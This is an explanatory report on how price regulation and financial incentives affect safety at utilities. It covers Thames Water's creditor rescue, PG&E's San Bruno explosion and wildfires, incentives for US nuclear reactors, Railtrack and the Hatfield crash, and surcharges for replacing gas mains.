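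Ministers have since gone further on ownership. *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed*, a September 2026 announcement from the environment department, Defra, says the bill will remove the legal limits, all below 3%, on the government's shareholdings in the English companies. Defra's *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds of water* announces eight regional councils to set local investment priorities. The consumer body CCW will become a Water Watchdog with stronger powers to demand action from companies and the regulator.

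### Thames Water

Thames supplies about 16 million people and owes around £20 billion. In June 2023 it asked its shareholders for £1 billion, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025). The following month they agreed to provide £750 million, but in March 2024 they refused to pay it and called the company's business plan "uninvestable" under Ofwat's conditions.

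In early 2025 the High Court approved an emergency loan to Thames Water of up to £3 billion at 9.75% interest, which would cost more than £290 million a year if borrowed in full. The Guardian reported that the court was told customers would pay for it through higher bills. Ofwat's allowed return does not follow a company's actual interest costs, so bills should not rise automatically. But customers could still lose out indirectly, because money spent on interest cannot go on repairs.

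The American private equity firm KKR withdrew from a rescue later that year, leaving Thames's lenders as the main bidders. More than 100 of them, owed about £17 billion, formed a group called London & Valley Water. In June 2026 the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said the group's offer did too little for customers and the environment. In September the EFRA Committee urged the government to reject the offer, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due*. In the autumn the lenders provided another £2.4 billion, enough to keep Thames running until autumn 2027.

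Thames Water's creditor group submitted what it called its final offer on 1 December 2026. LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* sets out the terms. The creditors would invest £3.5 billion in shares, provide more than £6.5 billion in new loans and write off £6.4 billion, or 40% of the main class of debt. They would take no dividends during a turnaround lasting nearly ten years. They would also set aside £1.47 billion to fix the company's problems, in return for a temporary waiver of some performance penalties. The government would get a golden share that would let it veto major asset sales and foreign takeovers.

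Thames Water's shareholders have already lost most or all of their investment, so further penalties for poor service would fall on its creditors or its repair budget. Waiving the penalties might help the company recover, but it would also weaken the financial pressure to improve service while service is poor.

The alternative to the creditors' plan for Thames Water is special administration, in which a court appoints someone to keep the water running and restructure the company before passing it to new owners. The law allows this if a company cannot pay its debts or seriously breaches its duties, but no government has used it for a water company. Alistair Carmichael, who chairs the EFRA Committee, argues in *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026) that Thames should already have entered special administration. Thames's board supports the creditors' plan as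 the fastest route to recovery.

Ofwat is still reviewing the offer. Thames is also asking its lenders to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, and a court will consider that request on 13 January 2027, according to *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors* (Wraight, 2026).

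## The Californian utility PG&E: a pipeline explosion and wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to most of northern and central California. The state regulates it by cost of service, which critics say leads to too much spending on reliability. Yet PG&E neglected a gas pipeline that exploded in 2010 and a power line that in 2018 started the deadliest wildfire in Californian history. The pricing rule contributed, because California sets prices from forecasts and PG&E kept much of the money it did not spend. But bad records, poor management and weak inspection did at least as much harm, and another company under the same rules made safer choices.

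### How PG&E could keep unspent money

At each price review, the California Public Utilities Commission forecasts PG&E's costs for the first year and sets the increases for the following years. For its gas transmission pipes and storage, PG&E could collect $514.2 million in 2011, rising in steps to $581.8 million in 2014, according to testimony filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2012). These sums did not depend on what the company actually spent. Until the next review, PG&E was therefore in much the same position as a British company under a price cap without quality payments.

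PG&E could also move money from one purpose to another. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the commission's office for representing customers, explained in a legal brief that the company does not have to spend according to the itemised requests in a price review. For gas transmission, the commission usually approved a negotiated settlement on total revenue, so in most years it set no official figure for maintenance.

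The commission already knew that money might not be spent on its authorised purpose. Between 1987 and 1999, PG&E spent $183 million less on replacing old gas pipes than the state had authorised, according to International Business Times' *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes*. When a member of Congress asked where the money had gone, the commission could not say exactly.

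### The explosion at San Bruno

At 6:11 pm on 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline 30 inches in diameter burst in a residential part of San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, traced the rupture to 1956. PG&E moved part of the line that year and used six short pieces of pipe, one of which had a partly welded seam. The agency concluded in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) that the flaw would have been visible at the time. It grew for decades, and the pipe burst when badly planned electrical work at a control terminal raised the pressure in the line. A pressure test would probably have revealed the flaw, but state and federal rules exempted existing pipelines from testing.

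PG&E used a database with many errors to decide which pipes to inspect and how. The database described the San Bruno section as seamless, which gave the company no reason to check it for a defective seam. An independent panel found that PG&E's experienced engineers knew the section had a welded seam. After the explosion, PG&E had to rebuild its gas records from scratch and test or replace pipes whose safety it could not document.

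PG&E also took 95 minutes to shut off the gas, because the line had no automatic or remote-controlled valves near the rupture. Its control room staff disagreed for some time about whether a transmission line had broken. A mechanic who saw the fire from his house went to the company's yard to get his tools, and he and a colleague closed the first valve by hand at about 7:30 pm.

The safety board found some of the same failings in two earlier PG&E accidents, in 1981 and 2008. It also blamed the state commission for not noticing that the company's inspection programme was inadequate. The board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said that PG&E had "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight", according to JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2011).

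PG&E accepted responsibility for the 1956 installation but argued that no reasonable operator would have found the flaw afterwards. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates replied that PG&E had itself admitted that an instrument sent through the pipe would have revealed the flaw.

### The audit of gas safety spending

The commission's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to examine how PG&E had spent its customers' money. Overland calculated that between 1999 and 2010 the gas transmission business had collected $430 million more than it needed to earn its allowed return. PG&E's own expert put the excess higher, and estimated that shareholders had earned an average return of 14.6% when the commission had allowed 11.2%. The company could therefore have afforded more inspections without asking for higher prices.

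Overland's other comparison, between safety spending and the amounts built into prices, was more contentious. The two sides reached opposite results for 1997 to 2010:

| | Overland's estimate | PG&E's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $39.9 million underspent | $43.1 million overspent |
| Capital spending | $116.7 million underspent | $262 million overspent |

Mark Wetzell, the judge who heard the case, accepted neither set of figures. He explained in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision* (2014) that both experts had to guess how each settlement divided its total between maintenance, investment and everything else. The commission had set explicit amounts only for 2004, and both sides largely agreed that PG&E had underspent that year by about $70 million, although not all of that money was for safety. A second audit, of the smaller pipes that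 serve homes, found that PG&E had left more than $50 million of maintenance money unused between 1999 and 2010, according to the Associated Press' *Audit* (2013).

Wetzell thought the question of authorised amounts was beside the point, since PG&E had a legal duty to spend whatever safety required. He relied instead on the company's internal budgets, which it did not dispute. They show what the staff who checked the condition of the pipes asked for in the three years before the explosion, and what they got:

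| Pipeline inspection programme ($ million) | Requested | Approved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| 2009 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| 2010 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 16.9 |

PG&E's planners had warned in 2007 that the programme needed at least $18 million in 2008 to meet a federal inspection deadline in 2012. Managers made up the shortfall by postponing inspections and using a cheaper method. The company's engineers had said they strongly preferred in-line inspection, which sends an instrument through the pipe to examine the metal. The cheaper method looks for signs of corrosion on the outside of the pipe, mostly from above ground, and is not designed to find bad welds. In-line inspection accounted for 54% of the miles that PG&E checked from 2005 to 2008, but only 13% in 2009 and 2010.

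An accounting change may have made this choice easier. In 2008 PG&E began to treat in-line inspection as a running cost instead of capital. This moved $3.8 million into an expense budget that managers were trying to cut, and the work no longer earned a return. PG&E began shifting to the cheaper method that same year, as Averch and Johnson's theory would predict, but the budget was so tight that the lost return may have made no difference.

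PG&E also cut spending that did earn a return. Until 2000 it had a programme to replace 15 miles of transmission pipe a year, which would have replaced 165 miles by 2010. Under the programme that followed, it replaced only 25 miles, and its budget documents describe the change as a way to save money. The gain from delaying investment between reviews can explain this cut, but the bias towards capital cannot.

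In September 2014 Wetzell ruled that the budget cuts were an unsafe practice and broke state law. He rejected the safety staff's claim that the offence began in 1998, because most of the evidence concerned 2008 to 2010. Across the whole case he found 32 violations, which counted as 59,255 offences because many had continued for years.

### The $1.6 billion penalty and the criminal conviction

In April 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty, the largest against a utility in the state's history, and PG&E's shareholders had to pay all of it. The Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015) lists its four parts: $850 million for work on the gas transmission system, $400 million in rebates to gas customers, $300 million for the state treasury and $50 million for other safety activities.

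An earlier proposed penalty came to $1.4 billion and would have sent $950 million to the treasury. Michael Picker, the commission's president, redirected most of that money to pipeline safety. Most of the $850 million for pipeline safety was for equipment that PG&E could not add to its asset base, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *California PUC fines PG&E record $1.4 billion for pipeline violations* (2015). Customers therefore got safer pipes without paying for them or for a return on them.

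The penalty was huge compared with the savings. Over the three years before the explosion, PG&E spent about $7 million a year less on its inspection programme than its staff had requested. Leaving aside compensation to victims, a $1.6 billion penalty would make such a cut unprofitable only if it raised the yearly chance of a disaster by more than about one in 230. PG&E's managers probably thought the added risk was far smaller, if they considered it at all, and they could not have estimated it from faulty records. Picker doubted that financial penalties were enough, saying PG&E was so large, with earnings of $1.6 billion in 2014, that it could shrug them off, according to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*.

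In August 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the safety board's investigation. The judge fined the company $3 million, the legal maximum, and put it on probation for five years under an outside monitor.

### The same rules at another gas company

The same state regulator oversaw Southern California Gas and also set its prices from forecasts. By February 2004, PG&E's managers knew that Southern California Gas had decided to rely mainly on in-line inspection and planned to inspect about six times as many miles that way as PG&E did. The two networks differ, and instruments cannot pass through some older pipes. Still, if the pricing rule had forced companies to use the cheaper method, both would have used it.

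Pricing also cannot explain the faulty weld or why nobody corrected the records for fifty years. Internal audits in 2007 found that one employee had recorded maintenance that nobody had done and that supervisors had signed blank forms in advance. PG&E cut its unionised gas transmission maintenance workforce from 302 to 220 between 1998 and 2010, which may have left supervisors too busy to check the work, but a larger staff with the same habits would not have produced reliable records.

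Better inspection by the state might have exposed all this. The commission's auditors checked whether PG&E had a programme on paper, which it did. They reviewed its written procedures and some supporting documents but did not dig up pipes. Preparing for the audit of May 2010, four months before the explosion, took up about two-thirds of the inspection group's time for six months.

### The Camp Fire and the bankruptcy

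Tree trimming and line inspections, like pipe inspections, earned PG&E no return. In 1997 a Californian jury convicted the company of 739 counts of criminal negligence after a line touched an untrimmed tree and started a fire. State investigators attributed more than a dozen of the October 2017 fires to its equipment, and many of those fires started after trees or branches hit a line.

The Camp Fire began on 8 November 2018, when a worn hook on a PG&E transmission line broke, as Energy Central's *Resilience Requires Doing What Matters* recounts. The fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. The hook was almost a century old. Replacing it would have cost very little, but someone had to climb the tower to see that it needed replacing, and according to the county's prosecutors, PG&E had made its inspections of the line less frequent and less thorough.

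State pricing explains less about the fire than about the gas pipes, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets the price of high-voltage transmission. The two regulators used different procedures, but neither let PG&E earn a profit on inspections. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The fine was about $3.5 million, again the maximum, and prosecutors charged no individual.

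Californian courts hold a utility liable for property damage caused by its equipment even if it was not negligent. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) puts PG&E's wildfire liabilities at $30 billion. These liabilities led PG&E to file for bankruptcy in January 2019. It emerged in July 2020 after agreeing to settlements of about $25.5 billion. Of this, $13.5 billion was for individual victims, half of it in PG&E shares, so part of their compensation depended on the company's future profits.

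Liability on this scale ought to have been a stronger incentive than any quality payment. But shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so beyond that point a larger fire costs them nothing extra. Managers also have to believe that a fire is likely enough to justify the spending, which is hard to judge when inspections are missing.

### Wildfire plans and a shared fund

A 2018 law requires each of California's electricity companies to submit a wildfire mitigation plan for state review. The plans include equipment improvements, such as burying lines and replacing poles, and work such as tree trimming and weather monitoring. The three largest companies now spend $9 billion a year to reduce wildfire risk, almost double what they spent in 2020. Special accounts let them recover much of this between price reviews, which reduces the old incentive to leave the work undone.

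The plans do not guarantee that companies spend the money where it is most needed. When PG&E began to clear all vegetation within twelve feet of its lines, inspectors found that it had not started with its most dangerous circuits. Companies' actual spending also commonly differs from their forecasts, according to *Burn Rate* (2026) by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre.

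A 2019 law created a wildfire fund of up to $21 billion to keep another fire from bankrupting a utility. Shareholders of the three large companies provide half, and customers provide the rest through a charge on their bills. A company with a state safety certificate can draw on the fund when claims exceed $1 billion in a year. If the commission finds the company acted unreasonably, the company must repay the money, usually only up to a limit based on its shareholders' investment. The law also barred the companies from earning a shareholders' return on the first $5 billion they spent on fire-prevention equipment.

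The limit on repayment lowers the companies' financing costs, since lenders no longer fear unlimited claims, but it also reduces what a careless company stands to lose. The certificate is supposed to make up for this. However, it depends largely on having an approved plan and suitable governance, and PG&E's gas inspection programme had also satisfied the state's auditors before the pipeline explosion.

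The Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025 threatened to exhaust the fund. Investigators suspected that equipment belonging to another utility, Southern California Edison, had started it. In September 2025 the legislature added as much as $18 billion to the fund, again split between shareholders and customers, and barred shareholders from earning a return on another $6 billion of equipment. It also asked the fund's administrator to recommend by April 2026 how the state might share the cost of natural catastrophes more broadly.

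### Burying lines or cutting the power faster

In July 2021 PG&E announced that it would bury 10,000 miles of power lines. A utility normally earns a return on buried lines for decades, but it earns almost nothing on fast-trip settings, because they only make existing equipment more sensitive. With these settings, when a branch touches a line on a dangerous day, the equipment cuts the power within a fraction of a second, before the fault can start a fire. However, customers lose power more often, sometimes because of faults that would have been harmless.

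Warner and colleagues compared these measures on the 767 local circuits that run through PG&E's high-risk areas. They trained a statistical model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to predict how likely each circuit was to start a fire on a given day. They then compared circuits and days with similar predicted risk but different protection.

| Measure | Reduction in fires started by trees or branches on high-risk days | Range of uncertainty |
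|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% | 67 to 90% |
| Wider tree clearance | 48% | 3 to 73% |
| Burial | 100% | Assumed, not measured |

PG&E targeted tree clearance poorly, so Warner and colleagues could compare cleared circuits with similar high-risk circuits that had been left untreated. Their estimate for fast-trip settings is less reliable because PG&E had switched these on across all its high-risk areas by 2022. They had to compare later years with earlier ones, and anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result.

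The study measured cost per building saved rather than per fire avoided, because a fire near a town does more damage than one in empty country. Fast-trip settings were the cheapest measure, even after counting what the extra power cuts cost customers. Combining them with deliberate shutoffs in extreme weather was also cheaper than burying lines. Wider tree clearance was the most expensive, because the vegetation grows back. The study therefore gives little support to the common suggestion that PG&E should trim more trees instead of burying lines, although the legal minimum of trimming still has to continue.

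Fast-trip settings also make burial less cost-effective. If a circuit would otherwise start fires that destroy 10 buildings, and burying it costs $10 million, burial costs $1 million for each building saved. If fast-trip settings have already prevented 82% of the losses, burial saves only another 1.8 buildings, at about $5.6 million each. Warner and colleagues' full calculation, which allows for the outages and trimming that burial avoids, finds that the settings raise this cost roughly fourfold. They estimate that fast-trip settings and shutoffs could provide the same protection as PG&E's 10,000-mile plan with little or no burial, saving about $30 billion.

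PG&E argues that burying a line permanently removes about 98% of the risk of starting a fire, while fast-trip settings leave some of the risk in place and interrupt supply. Burial also ends most tree trimming along the line. The company expects the cost to fall from $4.3 million a mile in 2020 to $2.8 million in 2026. *Assessing Benefits of Investing in Wildfire Mitigation*, from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, adds benefits that regulators often leave out, such as protection from other hazards and lower insurance costs for residents.

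Some of this is persuasive. Warner and colleagues counted only burned buildings, not deaths or smoke, and the 18% of risk that remains could include a fire like the one in Paradise. Burial may be worth its price on the circuits where a fire would do the most harm. A research summary from UC Berkeley's Goldman School of Public Policy recommends less burial and more use of fast-trip settings and insulated overhead lines.

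How PG&E earns its profit is still a reason for caution. In Warner and colleagues' model, cutting the assumed return on capital from 7.5% to 5% reduces the cost of burial by nearly 20%. If investors needed only 5%, every $1 billion of buried lines would bring them about $25 million more than they required in the first year, while a successful fast-trip programme would bring them nothing extra. The laws of 2019 and 2025 removed the shareholders' part of the return from a limited amount of this spending, but spending beyond those limits earns it in full.

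In November 2023 the commission approved burying 1,230 miles of power lines through 2026, well below the roughly 2,000 that PG&E had requested, and insulating 778 miles of overhead lines. PG&E still needs approval for most of the 10,000 miles it plans to bury. Before the San Bruno explosion, the regulator did not know how little the company was inspecting. It now has detailed figures on fires and costs for each measure, but it is still judging proposals from a company that earns more from the most expensive option.

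## Nuclear plants and railway track: rare accidents under financial incentives

Nuclear power and railways provide broader evidence than one company's disasters about whether strong cost incentives generally erode safety. Researchers have compared reactors under different price rules, and railways before and after privatisation. Neither comparison shows that safety got worse. But a good average safety record does not rule out serious neglect. In October 2000, for example, a British train derailed on a rail that was already due for replacement because of cracks.

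### Paying utilities to keep reactors running

A nuclear reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so a utility that shuts one down has to replace its output with more expensive electricity. Under ordinary cost-of-service regulation, American utilities passed the extra cost to customers through a "fuel clause", so a long shutdown cost shareholders little unless the state commission later blamed it on bad management.

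During the 1980s many commissions moved some of this cost onto shareholders by setting a target for each reactor's capacity factor:

capacity factor = electricity generated ÷ electricity generated at full power all year

Typically, a utility earned a reward for beating the target and paid a penalty for missing it. Martin, Baker and Olson (1991), in *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators*, surveyed these programmes for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. They counted 21, covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Only 11 tied payments to reactor performance by formula. In most of the others, the state commission used the targets as evidence when it reviewed a utility's costs.

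From 1980, Arkansas used a formula to set how much shareholders paid for replacement electricity when a reactor shut down. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor broke down and replacement electricity cost an extra $20 per megawatt-hour, the extra cost would be $480,000 a day. Under the original formula, shareholders would have paid about $43 million for a 90-day shutdown. Under a 1983 revision, they would have paid the full cost for the first 30 days and 10% after that, or about $17 million. The revision also cut shareholders' cost for each extra day of repairs after the first 30 days to $48,000, so the company had less reason to restart early.

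Arkansas Power and Light paid penalties every year from 1980 to 1987, about $130 million in total, and earned small rewards in 1988 and 1989. Its reactors may have run better, but the softer rule would also have reduced the penalties. Most utilities told Martin, Baker and Olson that incentive programmes had little effect on how they managed their reactors. At one utility, managers gave preventive maintenance a higher priority and increased the operating budget.

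California went further with PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant. A 1988 settlement, intended to last 28 years, paid the company for each kilowatt-hour the plant generated and made it bear the cost of equipment failures, long shutdowns and new safety requirements. PG&E therefore lost money whenever a reactor stood idle, but the settlement gave it no similar incentive to inspect its gas pipes.

### The nuclear regulator's policy statement of 1991

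The NRC feared that utilities would hurry repairs or postpone a necessary shutdown to meet a target. Its policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), warned the states especially against incentives with sharp thresholds or short measuring periods.

Suppose a state fines a utility $10 million if a reactor's capacity factor for the year falls below 70%. In mid-December the reactor is heading for 70.5% when its engineers ask for three days to repair a valve. The repair would lower the result to 69.7% and trigger the fine. If the fine were instead $1 million for each percentage point of shortfall, the company would pay about $300,000. The NRC recommended a fairly broad band around the target within which there would be no reward or penalty, and averaging results over three or four years. The same repair would lower a three-year average by less than 0.3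 points.

The NRC also objected to payments based on its own ratings of how well companies ran their plants. Massachusetts had included these ratings in a 1989 settlement for the Pilgrim plant, along with the capacity factor and five other indicators. The NRC used the ratings to decide where its inspectors should spend their time, and the inspectors depended on plant staff to tell them about problems they might otherwise miss. Staff might say less if their openness could cost the company money.

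The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had earlier argued that financial incentives should give safety as much weight as production, but it now opposed using the most obvious measure of safety, which made it difficult for states to reward safety at all. Most of the state commissions that commented thought sensible incentive programmes did no harm, while many utilities wanted the NRC to discourage them. The NRC believed the programmes had little effect on safety, although it had not studied the question in detail.

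### Reactors that left cost-of-service regulation

From the late 1990s, utilities transferred about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. These companies kept whatever they saved, and some policymakers worried that they would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing changes in safety at the transferred reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation. She allowed for differences in technology and size.

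Hausman measured safety by unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction ("initiating events"), fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. All of these fell at the transferred reactors relative to the others, though Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are infrequent. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same transfers raised output by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Reactors that run for more hours have more opportunities for something to go wrong, so even an unchanged number of incidents would have been a good result.

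Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009, so it may depend on a small number of events. Their corrections did not reveal a decline in safety. Hausman (2019) replied to the criticisms in the same journal.

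### Why the profit motive may have helped

Hausman's explanation is that unsafe plants lose money. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour and saves $15 of that when it stops. Each idle day costs its owner $600,000, so stopping for ten days to replace a worn part costs $6 million. If the owner ignores the part and it later causes a 100-day shutdown, the loss is $60 million. The repair is worthwhile if the chance of that shutdown is more than 10%.

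A utility that could charge customers for replacement electricity would have lost little in either case. But many regulated utilities already faced penalties for shutdowns. If those penalties were still in force, the difference between the two groups was smaller than in this example.

The calculation also depends on the NRC, which can order an unsafe reactor to shut down before anything fails. Its resident inspectors watch the work at the plants throughout the year, whereas the Californian auditors checked whether PG&E had a gas inspection programme on paper.

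The industry inspects itself as well. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, regularly visit each plant and give it a confidential rating, which affects the owner's insurance premiums. Companies have reason to inspect one another because federal law makes all reactor owners contribute if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed its insurance, and because a serious accident could turn the public against every plant.

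Oversight by the NRC and INPO may explain why owners with a strong reason to cut costs did not cut safety, but it covered both groups of reactors, so it cannot by itself explain why one group improved more. The transfers also moved some reactors to companies that already ran several others, and that experience could have improved safety under any price rule.

### What incident counts leave out

Hausman had to assume that plants with fewer incidents are also less likely to have a catastrophe. That is plausible for faults that interrupt production, but less certain for emergency pumps and generators, which stand idle in normal operation. A reactor can run profitably for years with a faulty emergency pump, and only testing or inspection will reveal the fault.

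Incident counts can also change because people report differently. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants improved compliance with reporting rules but did not affect the care managers took with safety. An increase in reports could therefore reflect better supervision. Emergency shutdowns are harder to conceal than minor faults, so this is less of a problem for Hausman's main measure. But her count of initiating events would also fall if operators became more reluctant to stop a reactor that ought to be off. The NRC had feared such reluctance in 1991.

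Hausman notes that her result might not hold if safety regulation weakened, or if an owner was about to close a reactor, because an owner with few future sales to protect may skip repairs. Around the time of deregulation, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted that the NRC had lost roughly 20% of its staff and budget over seven years. In 2026 the federal government was removing the principle that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026) reports that workers could receive up to five times more radiation without the extra precautions. Radiation exposure had fallen at the transferred reactors under the stricter rules.

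### Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment

Railtrack took over Britain's railway track, signals and stations when the government broke up British Rail, and joined the stock market in 1996. The rail regulator capped Railtrack's charges to train companies and required the charges to fall by 2% a year in real terms. Railtrack also had to compensate train companies for delays it caused. Contractors inspected and repaired the track, including Balfour Beatty at Hatfield, north of London.

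Because Railtrack had to pay for delays, some precautions were expensive. Suppose 100 trains a day pass over a cracked rail, a speed restriction delays each by two minutes, and Railtrack pays £20 per minute of delay. The restriction costs £4,000 a day, or about £1.3 million over 11 months. If Railtrack leaves the trains at full speed, it pays nothing until the rail breaks. This is another case of the multitask problem, with punctuality as the rewarded task.

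On 17 October 2000 an express from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at 115 miles an hour. Four people died and 70 were injured, according to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002). The rail had broken into more than 300 pieces, according to a BreakingNews.ie report on the safety regulator's reconstruction.

Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* recounts that defects in the rail were found 11 months before the Hatfield crash and that it was due for replacement. In late 1999, a problem with a rail in Durham had caused "widespread concern" among Railtrack's engineers about the type of cracking found at Hatfield, according to the North Mymms History Project (2023). Staff looked at the Hatfield rail in the week before the crash, but Railtrack's ultrasonic tests do not seem to have been designed to detect such cracks.

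Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash* reports that Health and Safety Executive investigators blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. These findings do not establish that anyone weighed the cost of delays against the danger, or that the price cap left too little money. The organisations responsible at Hatfield did not act in time on information that existed, whereas the people planning inspections at San Bruno did not know about the weld because PG&E's records did not show it.

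Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed speed restrictions across the network. The compensation and repairs cost hundreds of millions of pounds. In October 2001, after ministers refused further support, the High Court put the company into administration. Network Rail, which pays no dividends, took over a year later. According to the trade magazine Building, the courts cleared Balfour Beatty of corporate manslaughter but fined it £10 million for its part in the crash, later reducing the fine to £7.5 million. Railtrack's shareholders had lost far more, but only after the accident.

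### Accident rates after privatisation

One derailment cannot show whether the railway as a whole became more dangerous. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans, a specialist in transport risk at Imperial College London, examined British accidents from 1967 to 2003. British Rail had reduced its accident rate per train-kilometre for decades, so Evans projected the pre-privatisation trend forward from 1993 and compared the privatised railway with it. Every class of accident was less frequent than projected.

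Deaths in train collisions and derailments were higher than predicted, because 31 people died in a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. Evans (2013) saw no reason to attribute the severity of that accident to privatisation. He also found that accident rates in Japan, which broke up and began to privatise its national railway in 1987, were lower than the earlier trend predicted. He does not claim that privatisation made either railway safer, but he considers the results strong evidence that it did not make them more dangerous.

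Evans assumed that British Rail would have kept improving at the same pace. The privatised railway did better than he estimated if the easiest improvements had already been made, and worse if new technology would have sped up progress under any owner. He also compared ownership and organisation, not price rules, so his results cannot isolate the effect of Railtrack's cap.

Several reviews appear to support Evans but rely on much the same evidence. Rune Elvik's 2006 review of transport deregulation found only two usable railway studies, and one was an early version of Evans's. Matt Egan and colleagues searched for research on privatisation and health in all industries and found 11 usable studies among 13,359 titles. The only one on railways was by Evans. Evans also wrote the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which found no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety.

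Low accident numbers limit what any such study can detect. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, estimated that Britain could expect 0.17 fatal collisions, derailments or overruns a year. At that rate, the chance of having none in five years is about 43%. If the accident rate doubled, the chance would still be 18%.

Price control can also harm safety by leaving a railway short of money, as it did in the United States. Before deregulation, financial trouble led American railways to cut investment in track, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply in the 1960s. Safety improved after the railways gained the freedom to set prices, partly because they could afford to invest. But Congress had also strengthened the safety regulator and paid for better level crossings, so lighter price regulation accounts for only part of the improvement.

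To help prevent collisions, British regulations required a system that brakes trains approaching a danger signal too fast, and the railway had installed it by the end of 2003. Evans estimated its safety benefits at 18p for every pound it cost. No company under a price cap would have bought it for the savings, and the government's reasons for requiring it had little to do with how Railtrack earned its income.

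### Who finds the fault, and what it costs before an accident

Reactor owners and Railtrack both lost money when they stopped operating to make repairs. Reactor owners also risked losing much more if they kept running, because many faults stop production and the NRC could shut the plant. A cracked rail, by contrast, carried trains at full speed until it broke. Railtrack's compensation payments gave it a reason to avoid visible failures, such as a signal that stopped working, but little reason to look for hidden ones.

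Inspection differed too. Nuclear plants had resident federal inspectors, and staff from competing plants examined them for INPO. Railtrack relied heavily on contractors to both inspect and maintain the same track, so it needed enough engineers of its own to check their work. The OECD report lists among the risks of splitting up a railway that safety information may be lost between organisations. Britain's separate railway safety regulator did not have inspectors watching each stretch of line every day.

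Maintenance failures continued after the track changed owner. Network Rail had taken maintenance back from contractors by 2004, but in February 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that accident investigators named a missed track inspection as one of the main causes. The investigators also found that Network Rail did not fully understand how to design, inspect and maintain the part that failed.

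## Surcharges that pass safety costs on to customers

A company that can keep whatever it does not spend on safety has a reason to delay safety work, as PG&E did with its gas pipes. Regulators can remove that reason by letting companies charge customers separately for safety costs, outside the price cap or the ordinary price review. Most American states now do this for replacing old gas mains. Companies have replaced thousands of miles of pipe, but bills have risen, and it is much less clear that customers are safer.

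### Why safety costs leave the ordinary price

Suppose a safety regulator orders the capped company from the opening example to replace an old main at a cost of 100. If the cap made no allowance for the work, the company bears costs of up to 9 a year until the next review. Replacing the main four years before the review costs it about 35, compared with 9 if it waits until the last year. An American utility between price reviews is in much the same position.

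The usual American remedy is a cost tracker, also called a rider or surcharge, which lets a utility recover its actual costs for a particular purpose without waiting for a price review (Costello 2009, *How Should Regulators View Cost Trackers?*). Trackers became widespread for fuel. By 1974, 42 of 51 American jurisdictions had some form of fuel clause, and that decade's price shocks convinced nearly all commissions that utilities needed one.

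Commissions traditionally approved a surcharge, or tracker, only if the cost was largely outside the utility's control, unpredictable, and both large and recurring. Replacing old gas mains is expensive but does not fit this test well, because the company chooses which pipes to replace and when, and can forecast much of the cost. The case for a surcharge therefore depends on the delay between rate reviews and the danger of leaving old pipes in service.

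### What a company gains by skimping or overspending

The price-capped company in the opening section saved 10 a year by halving its pipeline inspections, so the full programme cost 20 a year. The table shows what the company would gain or lose over five years under other rules, assuming the regulator accepts all its spending as reasonable.

| Rule | What customers pay | Company spends 10 a year less | Company spends 10 a year more |
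|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | 20 a year, whatever the company spends | +50 | −50 |
| Full pass-through | The actual cost as it arises | 0 | 0 |
| Tracker with annual true-up | A forecast, corrected the following year | About 0 | About 0 |
| Account with refunds | 20 a year, less a refund of anything unspent | 0 | −50 |
| Use-it-or-lose-it allowance | The actual cost, up to 20 a year | 0 | −50 |

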